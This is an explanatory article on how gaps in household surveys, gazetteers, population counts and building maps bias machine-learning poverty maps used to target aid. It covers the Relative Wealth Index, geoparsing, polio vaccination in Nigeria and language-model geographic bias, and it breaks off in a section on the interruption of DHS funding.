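# How gaps in reference data skew the machine-learning maps used to allocate aid

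## How does a machine-learning map come to decide where aid goes?

A poverty map shows estimates of how poor people are in each part of a country. Governments and aid agencies use these maps for geographic targeting, or choosing who gets aid by where they live. Officials rank districts or villages from poorest to richest, then pay people in the poorest ones until the money runs out. For a long time, statisticians made these maps using only censuses and household surveys. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also built them with machine learning. They fit a model that links survey results to satellite images, phone records and similar data, then use it to estimate poverty in places the surveys did not cover.

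A machine-learning map depends on reference data, which researchers use to train, check or scale it. These data are mostly household surveys, lists of settlements and population counts, and they cover towns and easily reached villages better than small, remote ones. This is called coverage bias, meaning that some kinds of place or person are underrepresented in the data. How much harm it does depends on which step of making the map the gap affects, so it helps to know each step from the first interview to the payment.

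Machine-learning maps exist because the alternatives are expensive or out of date. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a standard household survey in poorer countries, at US$1.5 to 2 million a year for a single country, and official poverty figures often appear months or years late. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the country's last census was from 2011 and had no data on income, consumption or assets.

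The 2018 DHS in Nigeria interviewed households in only 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. The figure for comparable units was 16.1% in Indonesia and 32.0% in Peru (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022, *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*). In early 2020 the Nigerian government therefore had usable poverty estimates for its 37 states but not for any smaller areas. Programmes in Togo, Nigeria, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have since used satellite-based maps to help decide where aid goes (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022; Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023, *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*).

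### From surveyed villages to a finished map

The best-known map of this kind is the Relative Wealth Index, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Facebook (now Meta) published in January 2022. It covers 135 low- and middle-income countries in square cells 2.4 km wide. *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries*, by Chi, Fang and colleagues, describes the method.

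Chi and colleagues began with survey clusters, each a village or urban neighbourhood where DHS interviewers visit a small group of households. Among other things, the interviewers ask about fifteen assets and housing features, such as electricity, a refrigerator, a motorcycle, the floor material and the type of toilet. The DHS combines the answers into one number per household, the wealth index, which is the weighted sum of answers that varies most across households. Within each country the index has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a household at −1 is one standard deviation below the national average at the time of the survey. The index ranks people only within a country, so it cannot be used to compare a Kenyan village with a Peruvian one. Chi and colleagues averaged the index over the households in each cluster and used the averages as labels, the known answers from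 which the model learns.

The surveys covered 66,819 clusters and 1,457,315 households in 56 countries, but the data were spread unevenly across countries and years. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, lists each survey. India supplied 28,393 clusters, 42% of the total, while Senegal supplied 214. Nigeria's survey dated from 2018, Morocco's from 2003–04 and Indonesia's from 2002–03.

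The team then assembled 112 features, which are measurements available for every cell whether or not anyone has surveyed it. Twelve describe things such as road density, elevation, rainfall, population, night-time light and the number of mobile phone towers, Wi-Fi points and devices that Facebook detects from its own users. The other hundred summarise daytime satellite images. The team produced these by running each image through a neural network already trained to recognise objects using 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, then compressing the output.

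Nobody outside the DHS programme can match clusters exactly to map cells because, to protect privacy, the DHS shifts the published location of each cluster by up to 2 km in towns and up to 5 km in the countryside. The team therefore averaged the features over a block of two by two cells for urban clusters and four by four for rural ones, giving more weight to cells with more people. Each rural village's label is thus matched to a block nearly ten kilometres across, so the training data are less precise about location for rural places than for towns.

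The team then fitted a gradient-boosted regression tree, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained one model on all 56 countries without the DHS's sampling weights, so every cluster counted the same. A weighted version gave very similar predictions (a correlation of 0.9) and about the same accuracy.

Finally, they applied the model to roughly 19.1 million populated cells, including those in 79 countries that had contributed no survey. Where the population data showed ten or fewer people in a cell, the team merged it with its neighbours until the total reached at least ten, and gave every cell in the merged area the same score.

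### From the map to a payment

Governments rarely pay by grid cell. They pay by ward or canton, so someone has to turn cell scores into a score for each administrative unit. Smythe and Blumenstock give the usual formula:

unit score = Σ (s × p × w) ÷ Σ (s × p)

The sums run over all cells that touch the unit, where w is a cell's predicted wealth, p is its estimated population and s is the share of the cell that lies inside the unit. For example, a ward might consist of two cells, one with 900 people and a predicted wealth of −0.5, the other with 100 people and a predicted wealth of +1.5. The plain average is +0.5, which makes the ward look comfortable, but the population-weighted average is −0.3.

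A rule then turns scores into payments. Nigeria originally planned to give the same benefit to every household in the selected wards and nothing to anyone else. Togo added a stage. According to Aiken and colleagues, the government first selected the 100 poorest of 397 cantons on the map, a number it chose to favour poor villages without concentrating aid in a few regions. People registered to vote in those cantons could then apply by mobile phone. A second model estimated each applicant's poverty from records of calls, texts and mobile-money transfers, and those with the lowest scores received cash on their phones. The budget covered 29% of registrants. A household just outside the 100 cantons got nothing at this stage, however poor it was, because the phone-based model only ranked people from the selected cantons.

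### How to measure whether the map is right

Research on these maps often uses five measures, which can give conflicting results, as a small example shows. Suppose a country has ten villages of equal size and enough aid money for three of them. The table shows each village's wealth index, as a complete survey would measure it, and the map's estimate.

| Village | True index | Mapped index | True rank (1 = poorest) | Mapped rank |
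|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1.2 | −0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| E | −0.3 | −0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8 | 8 |
| I | 1.4 | 1.0 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 1.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 10 |

Variance explained, written R², compares the map's errors with the real differences between villages. The squared errors add up to 1.80, and the squared distances of the villages' true values from the average add up to 11.68, so R² is 1 − 1.80/11.68, or 85%. Many papers instead report the R² of a straight line drawn through true and mapped values, which is the square of their correlation. Here it is 90%. This version is higher because fitting the line corrects for a map that pulls every village's value toward the middle, as this one does with I and J.

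The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), which compares only the two orderings, is 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

By either measure this map is excellent, better than most real ones. Yet a programme that followed it would fund villages A, C and D, when the three poorest are A, B and C. Recall at a fixed budget is the share of the truly poorest places that get funded, here two out of three, or 67%. Exclusion error is the share of poor villages left out (B, one in three), and inclusion error is the share of funded villages that are not poor (D, also one in three). The two errors are equal because the number of villages counted as poor is the same as the number the budget can cover, so each non-poor village funded leaves out one poor village.

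Changing the poverty line can make the inclusion and exclusion errors differ. If the government regards A to E as poor, the same three payments have an inclusion error of zero and an exclusion error of 40%, and no map could reduce the exclusion error further with money for only three villages. An exclusion error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people counted as poor and how many the budget could reach. Some studies avoid the problem by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poor place has a lower score than a randomly chosen non-poor one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while the example gives 0.90 when A, B and C are the poor villages.

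All of this treats a village as a single unit. Poor households also live in better-off places, so a programme that selects only by place will miss them even with a perfect map.

Chi and colleagues report that the model behind the Relative Wealth Index explains 56% to 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on the test. The lower figure comes from the strictest test, in which the researchers train the model on one part of a country and test it on a separate part. Splitting clusters at random overstates accuracy, because a test village may be next to a training village and resemble it. Against census data from 15 countries, which were not used in training, the map explained on average 86% of the variation between districts within a country. It explained less of the variation between smaller areas. In Nigeria it explained 71% between local government areas but 50% between single cells, and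 in rural Kenya it explained 21% across 44 neighbouring cells.

How accurate the map appears depends as much on what it is compared with as on the size of the unit. Using a 2018–19 household survey in Togo, Chi and colleagues found that the map explained 84% of the variation in asset wealth between cantons. Aiken and colleagues compared the same map with household consumption in the same survey and found a correlation of 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Differences in how the two teams weighted cantons may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably because the model was trained only on asset wealth, which differs from consumption.

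Meta's *Relative Wealth Index* page still offers the index for download for nearly 100 countries, and the United Nations Development Programme hosts a copy, *Relative Wealth Index (raster)*, with 2021 as its data year. Two studies from 2026 still use the index. *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target* uses it to check its main wealth measure, and *Continental-scale assessment of spatial food market accessibility in Africa* uses it to compare richer and poorer areas.

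The relative wealth index by Chi and colleagues still relies on old surveys. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, an assessment for Indonesia, notes that the country's labels come from the 2002 survey, which the model paired with satellite and phone data mostly from 2018. Chi and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might fear. Where a country had two surveys, the earlier one typically explained 81% of the regional differences in the later one, and a model trained only on surveys since 2015 did about as well. Newer maps are not much more accurate. Marty and Duhaut (2024), in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, explained an average of 55% of the variation between clusters across 59 countries, ranging from 14% to 85%. They could explain only 4% of the changes in wealth over time, which is a reason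 not to use such maps to find the newly poor.

### Where reference data enter

Reference data enter this process at four points, and a gap does something different at each.

The surveyed clusters are the model's training labels, so they are its only examples of how a place's appearance relates to its wealth. Nigeria's 1,359 clusters represent about 159,000 map cells. If few of those clusters are remote hamlets, the model will score remote hamlets by their resemblance to other kinds of place. Chi and colleagues did find larger errors far from surveyed clusters.

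Reference data also provide the list of places to be scored. The Relative Wealth Index uses a population layer to determine which cells count as inhabited. Other projects start from a gazetteer, a list of named places with their coordinates. A settlement missing from the list gets no score and cannot be ranked, however good the model is. Administrative lists also vary. Chi and colleagues counted 387 cantons in Togo, while Aiken and colleagues counted 397.

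The accuracy test also relies on surveys. Smythe and Blumenstock checked the Nigerian map against a separate national survey that reached 22.9% of wards and left out Borno State because of insecurity. They acknowledge that the map's accuracy in the wards the survey did not reach is an assumption.

The last input is the population estimate for each cell, which sets the cell's weight in its ward's average. If the estimate for the poorer cell in the earlier two-cell ward were 300 instead of 900, the ward's score would rise from −0.3 to 0, with no change in anyone's wealth. Population estimates also affect how much a programme is expected to cost. Togo's statistical agency put the number of adults at 3.7 million and the United Nations at 4.4 million, so a programme promising a fixed sum to every adult would need nearly a fifth more money under the UN estimate.

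## How complete are gazetteers and other lists of settlements?

Each entry in a gazetteer has at least a name, a type such as village or river, and coordinates. Gazetteers give mapmakers a list of places to score and help aid agencies work out which place a written report is about. The largest free one is GeoNames. *Leave no Place Behind* (Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova, 2023) reports that it has more than 25 million names, with 4.8 million populated places.

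The operators of GeoNames combined lists of place names that governments and others had already published, and they let users add and correct entries. Many of the names outside the United States and Canada come from two American bodies, the Board on Geographic Names and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military and the intelligence services.

These source files overlap, so software has to decide when two entries describe the same place. *Digital gazetteers*, a research review by Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones (2025), explains that most methods compare the spelling of the names, the distance between the two points and the type of place. The software can lose a hamlet by merging it with a neighbour of the same name, or list a village twice by failing to match two spellings. It is hard to know how often either error occurs in GeoNames because its operators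 have not published their merging procedure, according to *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data*.

### Why some countries have so many names

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer* counts the place names GeoNames held in May 2013 in each square a tenth of a degree wide. The counts do not match where people live. The United States had a quarter of all names. Nepal came 11th, with more names than India and the United Kingdom together, apparently because the European Union had paid for a project there in 2001. Iran had almost as many names as Germany, although no Iranian institution appears among the main data sources. The institute's researchers think the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's interest in countries like Iran may explain this. Haiti stood out because volunteers had mapped it intensively after the 2010 earthquake.

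In *Mapping information wealth and poverty*, Graham and De Sabbata (2015) linked these differences to a country's wealth and population, and to its policies on internet access and open data. Population and wealth probably matter because more populous countries usually have more settlements to name, and richer states can afford detailed surveys. Open data and internet access probably matter because GeoNames can import freely released survey files in bulk, and volunteers need to be online to add the rest. A poor country with closed files and few people online is therefore likely to have fewer settlements listed, unless a foreign government or a disaster gives someone else a reason to map it.

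*A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers* (Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves, 2017) compared GeoNames with the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names, another worldwide list, used mainly by people who catalogue art and cultural objects. It used density maps, correlations and regressions to study all entries together, then populated places, streams, mountains and hills separately. The two lists differed widely, and the density of each type of place often changed sharply at national borders. Hills and streams do not become scarcer at a border, so these jumps must come from the source files. A few countries dominated the pattern for natural features. The thesaurus had 3,020,110 records in August 2024, and Getty states that the list is not comprehensive.

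To tell how complete a list of settlements is, one has to compare it with a better list, not just count its names. Great Britain has such a list in the records of its national mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey. De Sabbata and Acheson (2016) found that GeoNames and the Getty thesaurus were both far less detailed than the Ordnance Survey's lists and inconsistent with each other. Great Britain is one of the best-mapped countries in the world, so the gaps are probably larger in countries with no such agency, where this comparison is impossible.

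GeoNames also lacks population figures for many of the places it lists. The Oxford researchers found that most of its African and Asian place names had a recorded population of zero. When they counted only cities and towns, Europe's share rose and those of Africa and Asia fell. A zero for a village usually means that nobody entered a number, but software treats the village as uninhabited.

There is little sign that newer gazetteers have closed these gaps. Wijegunarathna and colleagues reviewed papers published mostly between 2000 and 2022 and found that most recent gazetteers merge or extend older ones, so a village missing from all the older lists is probably missing from the new one too. GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and edit, were the established sources that researchers used most. Volunteers can record changes quickly and know local names that officials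 do not, but they contribute much more in some countries than in others. Gazetteers also have no common standard for classifying places. In the US government's domestic gazetteer, "park" can cover cemeteries, lakes and museums, while GeoNames gives each of these its own code. Anyone merging two lists to find villages must first settle hundreds of such differences.

### Reports about a village, credited to a town

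Aid agencies receive far more reports than their staff can read, so some use programs called geoparsers to find the place names in them and link each name to a gazetteer entry. Many names belong to more than one place. The US state of Wisconsin alone has at least four inhabited places called Springfield.

When several places share a name, a common solution is to choose the one with the largest population. One of the three geoparsers compared in *Are We There Yet?* (2020) used no other rule. The comparison applied this rule to all three, because the available training data would have biased the alternatives. *How can voting mechanisms improve the robustness and generalizability of toponym disambiguation?* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes several other systems that look at context first and use population only when context does not identify the place.

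Suppose three places in one country share a name: a town of 45,000 people, a village of 800 and a hamlet of 100. Over a year, an agency collects 100 reports of food shortages that mention the name. The table shows where the reports came from and where the largest-population rule puts them.

| Place | People | True reports | True reports per 1,000 people | Reports under the rule | Reports per 1,000 under the rule |
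|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 45,000 | 90 | 2 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Village | 800 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamlet | 100 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is right 90% of the time, so researchers regard it as a good baseline. But the village and the hamlet now appear to have no shortages, even though the hamlet has the highest rate. An agency that ranked the three places by reported shortages would put them in the wrong order.

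Standard tests of geoparsers do little to expose this. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) left out about 8% of the names in its test set, mostly streets, buildings and venues, because they had no GeoNames entry. Researchers also often count an answer as correct if it falls within 161 km (100 miles) of the true place, a circle of about 81,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Togo. By that measure, the best method Hu and colleagues tried, which combines the answers of several systems, was right 86% of the time on average across 12 datasets.

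Belliardo and colleagues tested geoparsing on humanitarian reports and news articles. Specialists marked 11,025 place names in 469 documents from a collection of 15,661, and the team used them to retrain two programs that find place names. They scored the programs with F1, which combines the share of a program's finds that are correct with the share of the real names that it finds, where 1 is perfect. Counting partial matches, retraining raised the score from 0.85 to 0.93 for the first program and from 0.78 to 0.91 for the second. On 6,733 documents, the retrained version of the first program found 55% fewer places in the United States than the original. The team had no correct answers for those documents, but the drop suggests that the original program favoured Western places.

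The team wrote a ranking rule for the next step, linking each name to GeoNames. It ranks national capitals first, then countries, then places in the country the document seems to be about, then higher administrative levels, then settlements, and uses population only to break remaining ties. Two versions of this rule gave the correct answer for 79% and 80% of 543 locations, compared with 58% and 22% for two older methods. When the new rule chose the wrong place, the median distance from the right one was 83 km in one version and 62 km in the other.

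The rule was right for all 29 locations in the United States and Europe and for 84% of those elsewhere. About one location in eight had no GeoNames entry. The algorithm should have returned no match for these, but it did so only 48% of the time and otherwise attached the name to a different place that had an entry. The test was small, and one author labelled all of it, so the percentages are rough. Still, it shows that better ranking cannot make up for missing entries, because a report about an unlisted village is either lost or assigned to another place.

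### Settlements that vaccinators missed

In northern Nigeria, incomplete lists and maps affected which children received the polio vaccine. Vaccination teams work from a plan that lists the settlements to visit, and a settlement left off the plan may get no visit. In the early 2010s, Nigeria was one of three countries where polio was still endemic, and campaign managers knew that teams were missing settlements.

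*Tracking Vaccination Teams During Polio Campaigns in Northern Nigeria* (Touray, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to find areas that vaccination teams had missed, used from 2012 to 2015. Managers gave each team a phone that recorded its route by GPS, then uploaded the routes to a dashboard that showed which areas the team had missed. The dashboard can show that a team skipped a village on the map, but it can't reveal a village that is on neither the map nor the plan, so someone has to find the settlements first.

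Health workers have used satellite images to find settlements. In Chad, Ajiri, Okeibunor and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Poliovirus Outbreaks in the Lake Chad Sub-Region*, identified every settlement in the target districts, including hamlets, by hand from recent high-resolution images. Daniel Oyaole of the World Health Organization's Nigeria office reported in *Conclusions of the African Regional GIS Summit (2019)* that updated images reduced the number of children whom vaccinators had not reached in Borno State, Nigeria, from 102,000 in May 2018 to 71,000.

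The images may not explain all of that fall. *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs*, published in 2026, finds that more complete settlement data went together with better tracking and wider vaccination in northern Nigeria. It also lists insecurity, population movement and vaccine hesitancy among the other influences. Insecurity, for example, can keep a team from visiting a village even when it is on their list. The paper reports that the gains levelled off in Katsina and shrank in Zamfara.

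### Finding settlements from their roofs

Researchers have since automated much of this work. Several organisations now publish worldwide maps of buildings, most of them made by running machine-learning models on satellite images. These maps can show a hamlet that no gazetteer names, and they are used to produce the population estimates that serve as weights in poverty maps.

*A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, September 2026) checked seven of these maps against careful building outlines in 135 cities, communities and municipalities. Three of the maps give the outline of each building. Of these, Overture Maps, which combines OpenStreetMap with other sources, had the highest median F1, 0.79, compared with 0.56 for the Global Building Atlas and 0.46 for 3D-GloBFP. In the typical area, Overture found 93% of the buildings, and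 72% of its outlines matched a real building.

3D-GloBFP included only 45% of the buildings in the typical area, but its total building area was only 4.5% too low because it also contained outlines that matched no real building, which nearly offset the missing ones. A planner could still use it to estimate a city's total built-up area, but it is unreliable for finding unlisted hamlets.

The other four maps divide the land into a grid and estimate whether, or how much, each square is built up. Their accuracy rose steadily with the density of buildings, and was generally lowest below 20 buildings per square kilometre and highest above 300. Small or scattered settlements are therefore the hardest to detect, and they are also the most likely to be missing from a gazetteer. The test probably understates the problem, because Balogun and colleagues ignored buildings smaller than 20 square metres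 to avoid counting drawing errors, and this would also exclude small huts.

Overture's score may also be too high. Many of the reference outlines came from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, whose volunteers trace buildings for aid work. Overture uses OpenStreetMap data too, so some outlines may have been compared with themselves. Overture scored lower against outlines from an unrelated project.

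OpenStreetMap covers shops and businesses even more unevenly. In *OpenHamoye*, a working paper from October 2026, Oduntan combined nine open datasets on a grid of Nigeria with 762,751 cells, each about a kilometre wide. Satellite maps showed at least one building in 62.8% of the cells. Businesses from OpenStreetMap, Overture and similar sources appeared in only 1.62%, and 44.6% of the 124,663 businesses were in Lagos State. The table compares five areas using Oduntan's population and business counts.

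| Area | People (millions) | Mapped businesses | Businesses per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 26.4 | 55,661 | 211 |
| Oyo | 8.5 | 7,150 | 84 |
| Kano | 15.6 | 2,849 | 18 |
| Katsina | 9.0 | 570 | 6 |
| Federal Capital Territory | 8.6 | 24 | 0.3 |

The count of 24 businesses in the Federal Capital Territory must reflect missing data or a processing error, because the territory contains Abuja, the national capital. The figures for the northern states are harder to interpret. Kano, Kaduna and Katsina have 13.4% of the people and 5.2% of the mapped businesses. Some of that gap is probably real, since Lagos is much richer, and some of it arises because fewer people have mapped the north. The counts alone are not enough to tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

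Oduntan labels the business data low-confidence and biased, and states that none of the framework's scores measures poverty. But missing businesses still skew the scores, in opposite directions. Businesses raise a cell's "market potential", so an unmapped market town scores too low. They lower its "commercial readiness", which is meant to find places that could support more shops, so the same town scores too high on that measure.

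### Language models that work from place names

Some researchers now ask a language model about a place instead of using satellite images. The model's answer depends on what people have written about that place, or about other places with the same name.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, a location's coordinates, its address and a list of named places nearby, then asked them to rate it from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. The ratings ranked places well on measurable topics, and for infant mortality their rank correlation with real data reached 0.85. But the models also showed prejudice against people in poorer regions, rating them lower on attractiveness, morality and intelligence, where there is no correct answer to recall. Those ratings had a correlation of up to 0.70 with infant survival.

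Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, estimated household wealth in about 60,000 DHS clusters across Africa, surveyed between 1990 and 2020. They gave a language model only each cluster's place name, coordinates and year, and it wrote an estimate with its reasons. They then turned this text into numbers and fitted a regression to the survey results. In the paper's 2026 revision, the text-based regression explained 67% of the variation in wealth, compared with 63% for satellite images alone and 77% for the two together.

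That is impressive, but the test provides little evidence about remote villages because, as the team acknowledges, the surveys leave out remote areas. The place names are also approximate. The team looked them up from the published coordinates, which the DHS deliberately shifts, so a rural cluster could easily get the name of a neighboring village.

A version that searched the web did worse, explaining 61% at best. Its most common source was Wikipedia, which according to Hu and colleagues has articles with coordinates for only about one million places, while GeoNames lists about 12 million. For Kanzenze in Rwanda, the search returned an article on the surrounding Rubavu District and its capital, Gisenyi, with an urban population of 149,209. The program rated Kanzenze's wealth as medium. The search had matched the village to a description of its district, whereas the largest-population rule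 assigns a village's reports to a town.

Place names can also distort what a model reports from an image. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether buildings were damaged. With no place name, the models detected real damage in 68.5% of cases and wrongly reported damage in 7.4% of images of intact buildings. Naming the place where the disaster happened raised false alarms to 12.6%. Substituting the name of a place with no well-known disasters lowered false alarms to 2.5%, but also lowered detection of real damage to 54.5%.

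In a simulated rescue, the models had one team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They sent it to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site, rather than the damaged one, had the famous name. No human analyst checked these decisions, as one normally would in a real emergency, and the ordinary place names did not match the images. Even so, the results suggest that a village with no known history of disasters could lose help just because someone names it in the request.

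Chen and colleagues found no fix without drawbacks. When the question gave both the place and the date of the disaster, telling the models to rely only on the image cut the rise in false alarms from 14.5 points to 3.3, but the models detected 21.3 points less real damage. Giving coordinates instead of a place name changed false alarms by less than two points. Leaving out the location does not fully solve the problem, because the models infer where an image comes from. They reported more damage when the inferred country was at war.

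## Whom do household surveys and population counts miss?

Household surveys also start from a list. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which supplied the training labels for the Relative Wealth Index, visit a sample of small areas from a census list. People the census missed have little chance of being interviewed. Survey staff miss others later, when they list the households in a chosen area or decide who counts as a household.

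### How the DHS chooses households

ICF International's *Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012) describes a procedure meant to produce a sample that represents all women aged 15 to 49 and all children under five who live in ordinary homes. ICF is the American company that runs the surveys.

Survey planners start with the latest census, which divides the country into enumeration areas, groups of neighbouring households that census workers could conveniently count. They sort these areas into strata, usually the urban and rural parts of each region, and decide how many areas to sample from each stratum. They then pick areas at random, with each area's chance equal to the number wanted from its stratum multiplied by its share of the stratum's households.

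Staff then visit each chosen area, map its buildings and list every household. Central office staff pick a random sample from that list, usually 20 to 25 households if the area is urban and 25 to 30 if it is rural. Interviewers may not replace a household that is out or refuses. A household's overall chance of selection is the chance that its area was chosen multiplied by the chance that the household was then picked from the list. The survey weight is one divided by that overall chance, and it is the number of households the interviewed one represents.

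Suppose a rural stratum had 400,000 households at the census, and the budget allows 100 clusters of 25 households.

| Area | Households in census | Households listed | Chance of choosing the area | Chance for each listed household once staff choose the area | Survey weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 250 | 250 | 6.25% | 10% | 160 |
| Hamlet | 50 | 50 | 1.25% | 50% | 160 |
| Settlement that has doubled since the census | 250 | 500 | 6.25% | 5% | 320 |
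| The same settlement, if staff find only half the households | 250 | 250 | 6.25% | 10% | 160 |

A household in the hamlet has the same chance of an interview as one in the village, 1 in 160, so the sample represents people fairly. But the hamlet itself is only a fifth as likely as the village to appear in the sample. This is a problem for someone who needs examples of what a poor hamlet looks like from above, though not for someone estimating a national average.

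The last two rows show what happens when the census is out of date. If staff list every household in the settlement that has doubled in size, the survey weight doubles too and the national estimate stays right. If they find only half the households, the other 250 go unlisted and the weight stays at 160. An area that had no households at the census has no chance of selection, so a camp or slum built there since cannot enter the sample.

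### Who drops out at each step

Household surveys cover only ordinary homes, so by design they omit homeless people, nomads and other mobile herders, and people in institutions such as prisons, barracks, hospitals and refugee camps (Carr-Hill, 2012, *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals*).

Household surveys also miss people when they draw their samples from old census lists. Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues (2020) found in *Gridded population survey sampling* that the lists used for household surveys since 2000 were seven years old on average. One survey in Pakistan used a 15-year-old list, and one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used a 30-year-old one. Poorer people are more likely to be missing from an old list because their numbers grow faster and census workers undercount them more often.

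Survey planners can exclude whole areas that are too violent or too hard to reach. ICF International asks them to make any exclusions before drawing the sample and to keep the excluded area in one piece, so that the report can state which part of the country the survey covers. Teams also abandon clusters later because of floods or fighting. Analysts then treat those clusters as non-response and give more weight to the others in the same stratum. If teams reach 90 of a stratum's 100 clusters, each of the 90 counts for about 11% more. This works if the ten abandoned clusters resemble the rest, but people living with armed conflict are probably poorer than people in the calmer parts of the same region.

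Listing all the households in a chosen area is difficult. According to Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues, staff typically spend 5 to 15 minutes with residents, who may not want to mention an informal lodger. Staff may also assume that each dwelling holds one household, which is often wrong in crowded cities. Weeks or months can pass before the interviews, and people who move often may have left by then.

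Surveys can also miss people because of how they define a household. *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys* describes a test in which researchers surveyed small areas of Kathmandu, Dhaka and Hanoi using a broader definition and then applied the standard one. The standard definition excluded about 10% of the households. It excluded single-adult households most often, leaving out 47% of them in the Kathmandu sample and 95% in the Dhaka sample, which came from vulnerable communities.

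Some gaps affect better-off people more than the poor. In ICF's experience, richer, urban and better-educated people are less likely to agree to an interview. ICF corrects for this by raising the weights of respondents in the same stratum.

When the programme publishes the cluster locations, the last step, it makes them less precise but leaves nobody out. Staff record most positions to within 15 metres. To protect privacy, the programme then shifts them by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, and it moves 1% of rural clusters by up to 10 km. Since 2009 it has kept the moved point inside the same second-level administrative unit, such as a district, where possible. According to the DHS Program's *GPS Data Collection* page, staff without a GPS reading may take the position from a paper map or a gazetteer. An error in a gazetteer can therefore also put a cluster in the wrong place.

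### How many people are missing?

Carr-Hill tried to add up the people worldwide whom household surveys and population counts miss. The table shows his main figures, from around 2010, and the share of each group that he treated as both poor and missing.

| Group | Number worldwide | Share he counted as poor and missing |
|---|---|---|
| People in urban slums | more than 1 billion | 10–20% |
| Nomads and pastoralists | 217.5 million | 10–20% |
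| Armed forces, including reservists | 92 million | two-thirds |
| Registered refugees, displaced and stateless people | 36.5 million | all, doubled to allow for unregistered people |
| People in hospital | 20 million beds | all |
| Prisoners | 9.8 million | all |

His total came to between 171 and 322 million. He raised this to 300 to 350 million, or 4.5% to 5% of the world's population, to allow for unknown numbers of people in insecure areas and in households that are hard to define. If all of them belonged to the poorest fifth of humanity, surveys were missing nearly a quarter of that fifth. A year later, Carr-Hill (2013) gave a lower figure of 250 million in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*.

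These numbers are rough. The 10% to 20% figure for slums and nomads rests partly on informal conversations with census officials, and it adds 100 to 200 million people for slums alone. The estimate for nomads comes partly from livestock counts and is more than three times the roughly 66 million that recent country-by-country estimates add up to. Many reservists also live in ordinary homes, where interviewers can find them. Carr-Hill left out the often repeated figure of 100 million street children because it has no basis in fact. His work shows that hundreds of millions of people are missing, but the estimates are too rough to give a much more precise total.

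*How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* (Thomson, Leasure and colleagues, 2022) collects results from 13 articles and 10 follow-up surveys, in which statisticians recheck a census. On average, censuses missed 46% of people in slums, 6% in other urban areas and 7% in rural areas. The slum figures ranged from 5% to 100%, and their average may be too high because researchers probably study a slum more often when they already suspect a bad count. *Improving household surveys and use of data to address health inequities* cites studies that found 18% to 59% more people in Kibera, a large slum in Nairobi, than Kenya's census had, which means the census missed 15% to 37% of Kibera's residents.

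### A good national sample can hold few clusters of one kind

A survey can reach every household it selects and still give a mapmaker little data on some places. ICF's manual gives an example with 15,000 interviews in a country of 11 regions. Dividing the interviews in proportion to population would give sound national averages, but the smallest region would get only 384, which ICF considers too few to estimate its birth rate or child mortality. In another region, where only 13.5% of people live in towns, the towns would get 92 interviews, or four or five clusters.

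Planners can shift interviews toward small regions. The manual's alternative makes each region's share proportional to its population raised to the power 0.25, which narrows the differences between regions, and uses a similar rule to divide each region's interviews between town and country. The smallest region then gets 1,022 interviews, including 271 in its towns. The largest region's interviews fall from 2,803 to 1,680, so the national figures become slightly less precise.

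Survey planners can set aside clusters for regions and towns because the census list records which areas belong to them. They usually can't do this for remote hamlets, fishing camps or new slums, because the list doesn't identify them. If 2% of a country's households live in remote hamlets, a survey with 1,000 clusters and proportional sampling will include about 20 clusters there. That is the right number for a national average, but it gives a model only 20 examples from which to learn how hamlets differ from each other. Thomson, Rhoda and colleagues note that small-area estimates from this kind of survey are very uncertain in thinly sampled rural areas and in cities where rich and poor live close together.

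### The interruption of the DHS

Since 2025 it has also been unclear whether new surveys will be carried out. The Demographic and Health Surveys programme began in 1984 and has surveyed more than 90 countries, typically interviewing 5,000 to 30,000 households about every five years. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for most of it, at a cost of about $47 million a year, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* (2025).

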